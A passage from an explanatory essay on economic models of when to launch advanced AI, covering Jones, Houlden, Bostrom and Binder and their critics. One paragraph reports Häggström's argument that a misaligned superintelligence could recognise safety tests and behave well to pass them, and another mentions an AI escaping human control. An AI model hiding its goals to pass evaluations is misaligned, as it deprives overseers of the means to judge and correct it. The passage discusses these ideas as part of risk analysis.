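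That loss is real, but each person bears only a small part of it, unlike the loss of a cure. The woman who died waiting for the kidney cure lost 27 years of life. If growth alone had been delayed, she would have lost about 3 per cent of her last few months' income. Delayed growth matters most to people for whom a little more money makes a large difference. A family living on $3 a day whose income kept pace with the boom would have $8.15 a day after ten years, or $7.53 if the boom began a year late. For some families, that extra 62 cents a day would pay for a child's schooling or medicine.

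Workers' incomes might not keep pace with growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth of 18 per cent comes with a fall in wages of about 85 per cent, because machines do the work. Economists in the survey expected the richest tenth of American households to hold 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. A cashier with no savings could be better off for each year the boom is delayed, unless governments tax the winners and pay her some of the proceeds. Governments have not yet decided whether to do this.

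Governments could also protect the old. A government confident of the boom could borrow in 2035 to raise pensions at once, then repay the debt from the much larger tax receipts of the 2040s. The woman of 70 would then get some of the growth she wouldn't live to see. A government can't do the same with a cure that doesn't exist yet. Lenders would also want high interest if they doubted that the boom was coming, and the governments of the poorest countries already struggle to borrow, so old, poor people there would mostly go without higher pensions.

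## Charles Jones's model of AI growth against extinction risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the economic growth that AI could bring, given that the danger may come with it. The working paper later appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Jones wants to find out which of the model's inputs matter most. He doesn't expect an exact answer, because nobody can measure some of them.

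### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's model, a planner who wants the best for everyone controls a powerful AI. Each year the AI runs, consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grows by 10 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that everybody dies. The planner can stop the AI at any time. People then keep the wealth they have, but growth ends.

To simplify the mathematics, Jones has the planner choose the number of years *T* in advance and treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once. Consumption per person rises from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), where *g* is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), where *δ* is the yearly risk.

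Whether another year is worthwhile depends on how much people value being alive. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. For a person with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what the average American consumes. Jones calls this ratio *v*(*c*), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption.

Running the AI for one more year puts everyone's future at a 1 per cent risk. Since each year of life is worth six years of consumption, the risk costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption, and the growth adds 10 per cent. The planner should carry on. But as people get richer their lives become more valuable to them, and the planner should stop when

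*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is already 12 per cent on the first day, so the planner should never switch the AI on. Jones admits that both risk figures are "completely made up".

### What more money is worth to the rich

How long it takes for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption depends on how fast the value of extra money falls. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula that turns a person's consumption *c* into a number for how well off they are. Jones uses a standard one:

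*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*)

Death has a value of zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death. The higher the curvature *γ*, the less an extra dollar matters to someone who already has plenty. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, called logarithmic utility, and every doubling of consumption does a person the same amount of good. When *γ* is above 1, well-being cannot exceed *ū*, however much money a person has.

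Setting today's average American at 6 in each case gives these scores:

| Consumption | Logarithmic | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times | 10 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With curvature 2, infinite wealth would add one point to a life that already scores 6, while death would take away all 6. Someone with these preferences won't risk much for money. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount however rich someone already is, so there is always a further gain to take risks for.

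If AI carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, Jones finds that a planner with logarithmic utility runs it for 40 years. This makes everyone 55 times richer if they survive, but the total risk of extinction is one in three. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. With a curvature of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 per cent.

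Jones finds the willingness to gamble under logarithmic utility unappealing, and economists mostly assume a curvature above 1. But the ceiling on utility may rise if new products improve the best life that money can buy. Houlden (2024), in a forum post with the same title as Jones's paper, *The AI Dilemma*, credits this point to the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics or a telephone. If AI invented enough new products, its growth would be worth more than the table suggests.

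Jones also points out that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept AI's extinction risk in exchange for growth. If the risk is 2 per cent a year and curvature is 2, a planner who goes by average American consumption would never start the AI, while one acting for people who consume half as much would run it for about five years. A slowdown that suits people in a rich country could therefore leave people in a poorer one worse off, though extinction would kill both.

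### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones then changes the model so that all the danger comes on the day AI is launched. If humanity survives that day, it gets 10 per cent growth permanently, compared with 2 per cent if it never launches. He calculates the highest extinction risk at which launching is still better than never launching.

He also lets AI improve medicine. Without AI, everyone has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. In the medical version, AI halves that chance, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The last two columns replace 10 per cent growth with a "singularity", an extreme case in which everybody becomes infinitely rich on the first day.

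| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the rows for curvature 2 and 3, infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk above what 10 per cent growth justifies, but halving the death rate makes the acceptable risk four to fourteen times as high.

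Jones says that longer life and extinction are "in the same units". Both change how many years people live, whereas each extra dollar of consumption is worth less than the last. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and 1 per cent of people die each year, so each year counts for 2 per cent less than the one before and an endless future is worth 50 years at full weight. Halving the death rate reduces the annual decline to 1.5 per cent and makes the future worth 67 years. A one in four chance of losing those 67 years exactly cancels the gain, which is why the break-even risks for curvature 2 and 3 are all a little above 25 per cent.

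Doubling life expectancy is a very large medical gain. With curvature 2 and 10 per cent growth, adding only the 17.4 years that ending ageing-related disease would bring raises the acceptable risk in Jones's formula from 4.9 to about 12 per cent. Even this smaller medical gain is worth more than the economic gain.

The figures don't depend on counting future generations. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but the formula uses only the difference between the discount rate and the birth rate. A planner who ignored all future births and discounted the lives of people now alive by 1 per cent a year would get the same table. On the person-affecting view, then, the model supports haste strongly if AI brings medical gains and weakly if it brings only wealth.

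In the model, the risk of dying does not rise with age. A child and an 85-year-old woman both have a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so both can expect to live another century. In reality, the woman would accept a much higher extinction risk than the child for the same medical advances, and a single cutoff for acceptable risk hides that disagreement.

### Launching never, or a year later

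A cutoff of 29 per cent would justify launching an AI with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone only if the alternative were never to launch it. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk falls, and that his calculations apply once it can't fall any further.

Jones's formulas can also be used to calculate how far the risk must fall during a delay to make waiting worthwhile. For example, the risk might be 2 per cent today, and the planner might be able to wait one year, with ordinary growth and death rates, before launching.

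| Utility | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.70 points | 1.10 points |
| Curvature 2 | 0.16 points | 0.62 points |

With a curvature of 2, someone who wants AI only for the growth should wait a year if that cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1.84 per cent. Someone who expects AI to double lifespans should wait only if the risk falls to about 1.4 per cent. That reduction of about 0.6 points is close to the 0.76 points obtained by attributing every death in the world during a year's delay to the delay, because doubling everyone's life expectancy is a similarly optimistic assumption.

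In the model, waiting also lowers the extinction risk a planner will accept, because ordinary growth makes people richer and richer people have less to gain from a boom. After 35 years of 2 per cent growth, consumption has doubled, and with curvature 2 the acceptable risk for growth alone drops from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent.

The comparison with never launching AI matters most when Jones considers people who care about the distant future. He lowers the discount rate until later generations count for almost as much as the present one. If AI brings a singularity but no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with curvature 2, and approaches zero as the discounting disappears. This agrees with Bostrom's 2003 argument that extinction is worse the more the future counts. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent.

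Jones explains that every later generation would also enjoy the longer lives, so a larger future increases the benefit as well as the loss from extinction. In his simplest illustration, the same number of people are born every year forever. Doubling their lifespans doubles total future welfare, so a planner who only adds up welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

The coin toss makes sense only if humanity has one chance at long life. If it could get the same medicine a year later, waiting would deny longer lives to one year's worth of people out of a very long future. The planner who accepts a 91 per cent risk rather than give up the medicine permanently would wait a year to cut the risk by half a percentage point or less. The 91 per cent figure is therefore an argument against a permanent ban, but it gives almost no reason to launch this year instead of next.

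To the model's planner, a plague that kills a tenth of the population is also as bad as a one in ten chance that everyone dies, because either way each person has a 10 per cent chance of death. Jones notes that many people think the two are different, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs. On the impersonal view, the risk of extinction is worse, because the survivors of a plague would have descendants.

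### A pause that makes AI safer

A different weakness of the version with a yearly risk is that the risk stays at 1 per cent from the AI's first year to its fortieth. An AI that had done no harm for decades would presumably look safer than a new one, unless it was also growing more capable. Jones also assumes that the planner can switch the AI off after 40 years, by which time it would have produced almost everything anyone owned. The planner couldn't do this if the AI had escaped human control.

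Houlden's version keeps the yearly risk, but the economy now grows by 2 per cent a year whenever the AI is off, and the planner can make the AI less dangerous by pausing before starting it.

Ordinary growth of 2 per cent weakens the case for running the AI, because consumption keeps growing after the AI is stopped. With almost logarithmic utility, 10 per cent AI growth and a 1 per cent risk, it cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. With a utility curvature of 2, it is enough to keep the AI off altogether. Ordinary growth changes these results less when AI growth is 30 per cent, because 2 per cent is small by comparison.

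Houlden then modelled a six-month pause, with AI growth at 30 per cent, and assumed that it would cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause made people better off only if utility was close to logarithmic, and then only if the planner discounted the future very little or the risk fell to 0.9 per cent. The largest gain in the value of the future was 3.27 per cent, and the losses were around 0.4 per cent.

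With strong curvature, a pause removes little risk. By Jones's stopping rule, a planner with curvature 2 would run such an AI for only about five years, at a total risk of roughly 5 per cent. Cutting that risk by a twentieth or a tenth lowers it by a quarter or half of a percentage point, and the planner has to delay very fast growth to get it. With logarithmic utility the AI runs for decades, so a small cut in the yearly risk adds up. Oddly, the planners most willing to gamble on AI in this model therefore gain the most from pausing first, because they run it for longer and have more years of risk to reduce.

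Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10 or 20 per cent for every year of waiting. At 10 per cent, a five-year pause cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27 per cent. He originally found that many planners shouldn't pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had returned answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. After correcting it, he found that some of those planners should pause.

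Jones warns against taking any of the numbers literally, and says a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research during it. He leaves out what people might learn during a pause. When nobody knows whether an AI is dangerous, waiting is valuable because it preserves the option not to launch it, which extinction would eliminate. In his model, AI also raises growth without improving medicine, so the model probably overstates the gain from a pause for anyone who expects AI to lengthen lives.

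### Paying for safety without waiting

If a pause is worthwhile because of safety research, a government could fund more of that research without pausing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous.

Jones starts with COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk in the United States. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output while trying to avoid it. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than yearly US output per person. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI well above 1 per cent.

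The amount worth spending also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent within ten years, and no amount of spending could remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones changed one assumption at a time to see how much the answer moved:

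| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Spending works less well | 7.2% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

He then ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did almost nothing to reduce it. The effect of spending on risk is the model's weak point, since nobody knows how much danger a billion dollars of safety research removes, and the range Jones drew from is a guess. He counted only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes,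 without appealing to distant generations.

Safety spending can be compared with delay by expressing both in years of consumption. In Jones's main case, spending totals about 1.6 years of income over the decade and removes a third of a percentage point of risk. In his launch model, with curvature 2 and a 1 per cent risk, each person loses the equivalent of about 0.6 years of consumption from a one-year delay if AI brings only growth, and 2.9 years if it also halves the death rate. If a year's delay also removed a third of a point of risk, people would lose less from delay than from spending if AI brings only growth, but more if it also halves the death rate. A government could do both, and the research it funded would probably make any delay more useful.

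In January 2026 Jones was still recommending spending at least 1 per cent of American output on AI safety, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told him. Jones doesn't expect AI companies to provide the money. Each company reasons that the others will race ahead whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it should keep racing. One of his suggestions is a tax on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to fund safety research. The tax would also slow AI a little by making training more expensive.

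## Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

Jones's cutoffs don't settle when to launch AI, which is the subject of Bostrom's early 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Bostrom assumes that it could eventually stop people ageing. He counts only people alive today, and looks for the launch date that would give them the longest and best lives on average.

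### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building AI to bypass surgery, whereas some people who fear AI compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Without the operation, a man with advanced heart disease can expect to live for several months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation makes him much more likely to die that day, but if it works he gets many more years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but he might die first.

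The surgery comparison treats everyone alive as the patient, and ageing and everything else that kills people today as the disease. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks life without AI is safe. But it suits a man of 85 far better than a girl of ten, who can expect to live for decades without the operation. Also, when an ordinary patient dies in surgery, his family survives, whereas a failed launch would kill the family too, whether or not they had agreed to it.

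### Launching now or never

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have a constant death rate of about 0.07 per cent a year, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If launching today has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people would live another (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97 per cent.

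The limit also depends on how good those years are. Let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard before launch and *m*₁ the hazard afterwards, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now then beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
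| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, people gain 20 extra years, close to the 17.4 that Ashwin and colleagues estimated for ending every ageing-related disease. That gain would not require slowing ageing itself.

When readers online called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it was, somewhat, and said he had only wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even if the risk is high. But a figure that large strongly affects the result even when it is unlikely. If AI had a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and a nine in ten chance of giving them 60, the average would be 194 years. The limit on acceptable risk would then be 79 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if people were certain to get 60 years.

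### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, and some people die before it arrives. To weigh these against each other, Bostrom assumes that a launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*₀, and that this risk falls at a constant rate *r*. If the launch happens after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

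The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years people would have afterwards. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Forty remaining years correspond to a hazard of 0.025, or 2.5 per cent a year, and 1,400 years to one of 0.0007. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *r* is 0.105 and *p** is 18.6 per cent. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the delay would also lose about two points. The risk takes eight months to fall to 18.6 per cent if it starts at 20 per cent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

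If people would live only 60 years after the launch, they have less to gain by hurrying, so in the model the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to 6.4 per cent. That takes 10.8 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 19.5 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

The best wait also depends on how fast safety research works, and not in a simple way. The table goes back to the case of 1,400 years:

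| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

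If research achieves almost nothing, people who wait die for almost nothing, so it is better to launch at once even at a terrible risk. If research works very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come from high starting risks and fairly slow progress. (One entry that Bostrom prints for such a case seems to be a slip. For a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year he gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

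Under the model, the time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, not after a fixed number of years, so a planner who repeats the calculation later gets the same launch date. One reader worried that each new calculation would give the same wait again, so the launch would never come. That would happen only if the risk had stopped falling.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds features that people's real preferences might have. The table shows their effect when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. The percentages come from his formulas, except the range in the last row, which comes from his table of risks at launch.

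| Version of the model | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 1,400 years after launch | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life ten times as good | 32.4% | None | 4.1 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good | 24.7% | None | 6.7 years |
| Discounting, life twice as good, and risk aversion | 18 to 21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

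At a 3 per cent annual discount rate, an expected 1,400 years of life after a successful launch is worth only 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people can already expect are worth 18. If life after the launch is no better than life now, the highest risk of annihilation at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

If life after the launch is much better, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait, because impatient people also dislike waiting for the better life to begin. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after the launch is as good as now, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life after the launch is twice as good.

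The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the optimal wait, but only up to a point, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3 per cent discount rate and risk falling by 10 per cent a year, launching is never optimal in the model while the risk is above 34 per cent, however good life afterwards would be.

Bostrom models risk aversion with the same kind of curvature as Jones, but applies it to years of life instead of money. He takes a value of 0.26 from studies of how people trade off years of life, which makes the 1,000th year worth much less than the 50th. He notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, and someone with this curvature would also refuse. But that person would accept if heads turned 40 remaining years into a little over 100. Many people would refuse that toss too, so 0.26 probably understates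 how cautious people are about a gamble on this scale.

Some people believe that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and grants that it would significantly lengthen the best delay before launch. He rejects it because he thinks their actual objection is to frailty, pain and loneliness, which AI medicine is supposed to remove. He also points out that old people value their time even under present conditions. In one study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their next twelve months they would trade for excellent health, and over two in three would part with no more than a month.

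### Deaths that come too early

Bostrom's model, like Jones's, uses the same yearly chance of dying at every age, in this case 2.5 per cent. This gets the average remaining life right but puts too many deaths in the early years. At that rate, about 205 million people would die in the first year of waiting, when the real number is about 63 million. Most people now living will die several decades from now, so a short wait loses far fewer lives than the model implies.

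The rule for the launch date still works if *m*₀ is the real death rate at the time. With a death rate of 0.77 per cent instead of 2.5, and risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the rule delays launch until the risk is about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the wait is eleven years instead of eight months, or about ten years if the death rate rises as today's population ages. The correction is smaller in the version with discounting and a life twice as good. There, the risk at which to launch falls from about 25 to 16 per cent, and the wait from a 20 per cent start rises from zero to a little over two years. The recommendation to hurry therefore comes partly from the 2.5 per cent death rate, a simplification that makes the mathematics easy.

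The model also assumes that rejuvenation reaches everyone on launch day, whereas new drugs take about a decade to test. If people went on dying at the old rate for ten years after the launch, the prize would shrink from 1,400 to 1,100 years, but the risk at which to launch would fall only from 18.6 to 18.5 per cent. This is because a year's delay to the launch would still delay rejuvenation by a year, just as with the Alzheimer's drug that takes eight years to test.

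### A pause once the system exists

So far the model treats safety research as equally useful in every year. Bostrom expects it to be most useful just after AGI first becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with the research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would soon slow.

Bostrom divides the time after AGI becomes available into four phases. Risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. The table shows his results for AGI that is available immediately, with the 5 per cent rate in the third phase. The last column shows the starting risk reduced at his rates.

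| Risk when AGI becomes available | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

Each of these pauses ends exactly when a phase ends, because waiting is worthwhile while safety research is fast but not once it slows down. The 16-month pause therefore reflects Bostrom's choice of a year for the second phase. Safety research plausibly goes faster once researchers have the real system to study, but nobody has measured how much faster or for how long. A 16-month pause is several times longer than the few months' lead he thinks any company has, so a leading company probably couldn't pause that long without its rivals' agreement.

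Bostrom also considers a planner who could speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose a launch today would have a 20 per cent risk, AGI is 20 years away, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. If the planner can't change the date, the best choice is to launch as soon as AGI arrives, when the risk is 2.4 per cent. If the planner can bring AGI forward, the best choice is to have it now, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10 per cent.

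The planner in this example accepts eight more percentage points of extinction risk to launch 18.7 years sooner. In the model, 37 per cent of people alive today would die during those years. At real death rates, the figure would be closer to 15 per cent, which is still more than the eight points of added risk. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has a reason to hurry here, but a much weaker one than in the model. For someone who also cares about later generations, quadrupling the risk of extinction would be a very strong reason against launching sooner.

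### Changing death rates and safety tests

Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall around the time AGI arrives, because dangerous uses of AI could spread faster than new medicines. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would be somewhat shorter. If it fell at once to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be longer, but not dramatically longer unless people also discounted the future very little.

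One reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without AGI. The criticism is fair, because the best launch date depends heavily on that estimate. If ordinary medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 to 80 years, then under the basic formula the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to 10 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the wait would grow from eight months to six and a half years. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, though it had been slow so far. Anyone who wants more time for AI safety therefore has a reason to fund research on ageing.

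In the last version of the model, the planner can also learn how dangerous the system is by testing it. The planner doesn't know whether the risk at the start is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and thinks each equally likely. The planner runs a test each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Before the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the planner's estimate to about 24 per cent and a failure raises it to about 64.

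The planner then launches early if the system keeps passing its tests and waits longer if it keeps failing, whereas a launch date fixed in advance couldn't respond to the results. In most cases the expected pause is short but not zero. Bostrom says the tests are usually too crude to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. He also warns that they are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

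Real tests could mislead in a way that the tests in Bostrom's model don't. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, would probably understand its situation well enough to hide this. In Bostrom's model, the most dangerous systems fail tests most often. If they could recognise a test and behave well, they would pass, and the planner would launch them sooner.

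### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI, then be ready to slow down while they test it, scale it up and deploy it. He adds that giving more weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain and can least afford to wait.

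He also writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. The models treat the launch date as something one person could set, but many governments and companies influence it, and an attempt to delay it could leave the world worse off than no attempt. The calculations also provide little information about the current risk, which affects the best choice more than almost anything else. With the same preferences and the same rate of safety progress, someone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent should launch at once, while someone who thinks it is 50 per cent should wait for years.

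### The same problem for humanity as a whole

Damon Binder presented a similar model in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). His planner wants humanity to survive and realise its potential, and doesn't count how many individuals die of old age before deployment. The only danger in waiting is that a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster might wipe out humanity first. If the yearly risk of that is *h*, and AI risk falls at a yearly rate *r*, the planner should deploy the AI when its risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). If *h* is 0.1 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent, that is about 1 per cent.

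Bostrom's formula becomes Binder's if people live so long after the launch that *m*₁, their yearly chance of dying, is almost zero. The only remaining difference is that one planner counts each person's yearly chance of dying, 2.5 per cent, and the other counts humanity's yearly chance of extinction, 0.1 per cent. Switching from the first to the second lowers the acceptable risk from 19 per cent to 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, it also lengthens the wait from a few months to about 30 years.

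Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In his model any constant background risk eventually leads to extinction, so it is always right to deploy the AI at some point. He also noticed that a government worried about its own survival would accept more risk than is best for humanity. If it put its yearly risk of destruction at 1 per cent, it would deploy an AI with a 9 per cent chance of disaster. If researchers then published a technique that cut the AI's risk from 15 per cent to 5, the government would now deploy it, although humanity should still wait. Making AI safer could therefore increase the danger, because somebody reckless might then be willing to use it.

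### What the model leaves out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online discussion of the paper that Bostrom measures welfare too narrowly, because people want things that a count of good years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they can understand. Kulveit also wrote that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate and the patient's wishes play no part.

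Bostrom replied that the patient would normally make the final decision, but that someone could still help him by working out the trade-offs. He didn't claim that counting only the welfare of the living is correct, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to examine complicated ethics one part at a time. He said that people's love for their children is a reason to wait and their love for their parents is a reason to hurry. He also said that AI might explain the world better than anyone can now. He conceded that the wish for humanity to go on belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, and that he had "lamely" set it aside.

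That last wish could change the answer. Another commenter argued that counting only existing people had practically settled the result in advance, and that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, made the restriction plain, and that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The commenter agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this was very different from not minding if there were none.

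In Bostrom's model, even a modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait before launch. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy is highest with a launch after eight months, when people can expect about 1,121 more years on average. Waiting ten years instead reduces this by 9 per cent, to about 1,023 years, but cuts the risk of extinction from 18.6 to 7 per cent. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity more likely to continue would wait almost eleven years.

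The model also has only two outcomes, a long good life or death. Some readers worried about a third, in which the few people who control a superintelligence rule everyone else permanently. If AI can make lives last 1,400 years, it can make miserable lives last that long too, and these would count as heavily against launching as good ones count for it.

Häggström was harsher than most. He had known Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing extinction risk, and the paper shocked him. But the paper was less of a reversal than he suggests. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, already records that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. Bostrom's 2003 paper made a similar point.

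Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when somebody objects. If critics call the paper reckless, Bostrom can say he only calculated what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, particularly if disaster could strike before he publishes the other. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan as if they were arguments for speeding up. Bostrom called that plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

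Häggström also objects that in some cases the paper recommends launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk of catastrophe. The basic model does recommend this, but only if safety research will never achieve anything and people don't discount the future at all. In the version with discounting, risk aversion and a life twice as good, a planner who can't make AI any safer should never launch at an 80 per cent risk, but would still launch at 50 per cent, which most people would probably also find shocking.

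In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader objected that, under the basic model, it would then be worth launching even if this were certain to kill just under 97 per cent of people, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that horrific. As with the plague in Jones's model, anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think a nearly 97 per cent chance of extinction is even worse.

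Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The basic model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and later versions include some of what it ignores. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and a lottery with few winners has an extremely unequal outcome.

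These replies show why the certain killing of 97 per cent is worse in some ways than the gamble. The gamble is still worse in another way, because it might leave nobody alive. The reader also noted that the problem remains at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the chance of killing everyone still alive reaches 32 per cent. By then, about a fifth of today's population would have died waiting.

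## Emma Pierson's essay, and what people alive today want

Bostrom compares everyone alive to a patient who would gain from an early operation. Emma Pierson has more reason than most people her age to see herself as that patient, but she wants to wait. She explained why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026. She is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026).

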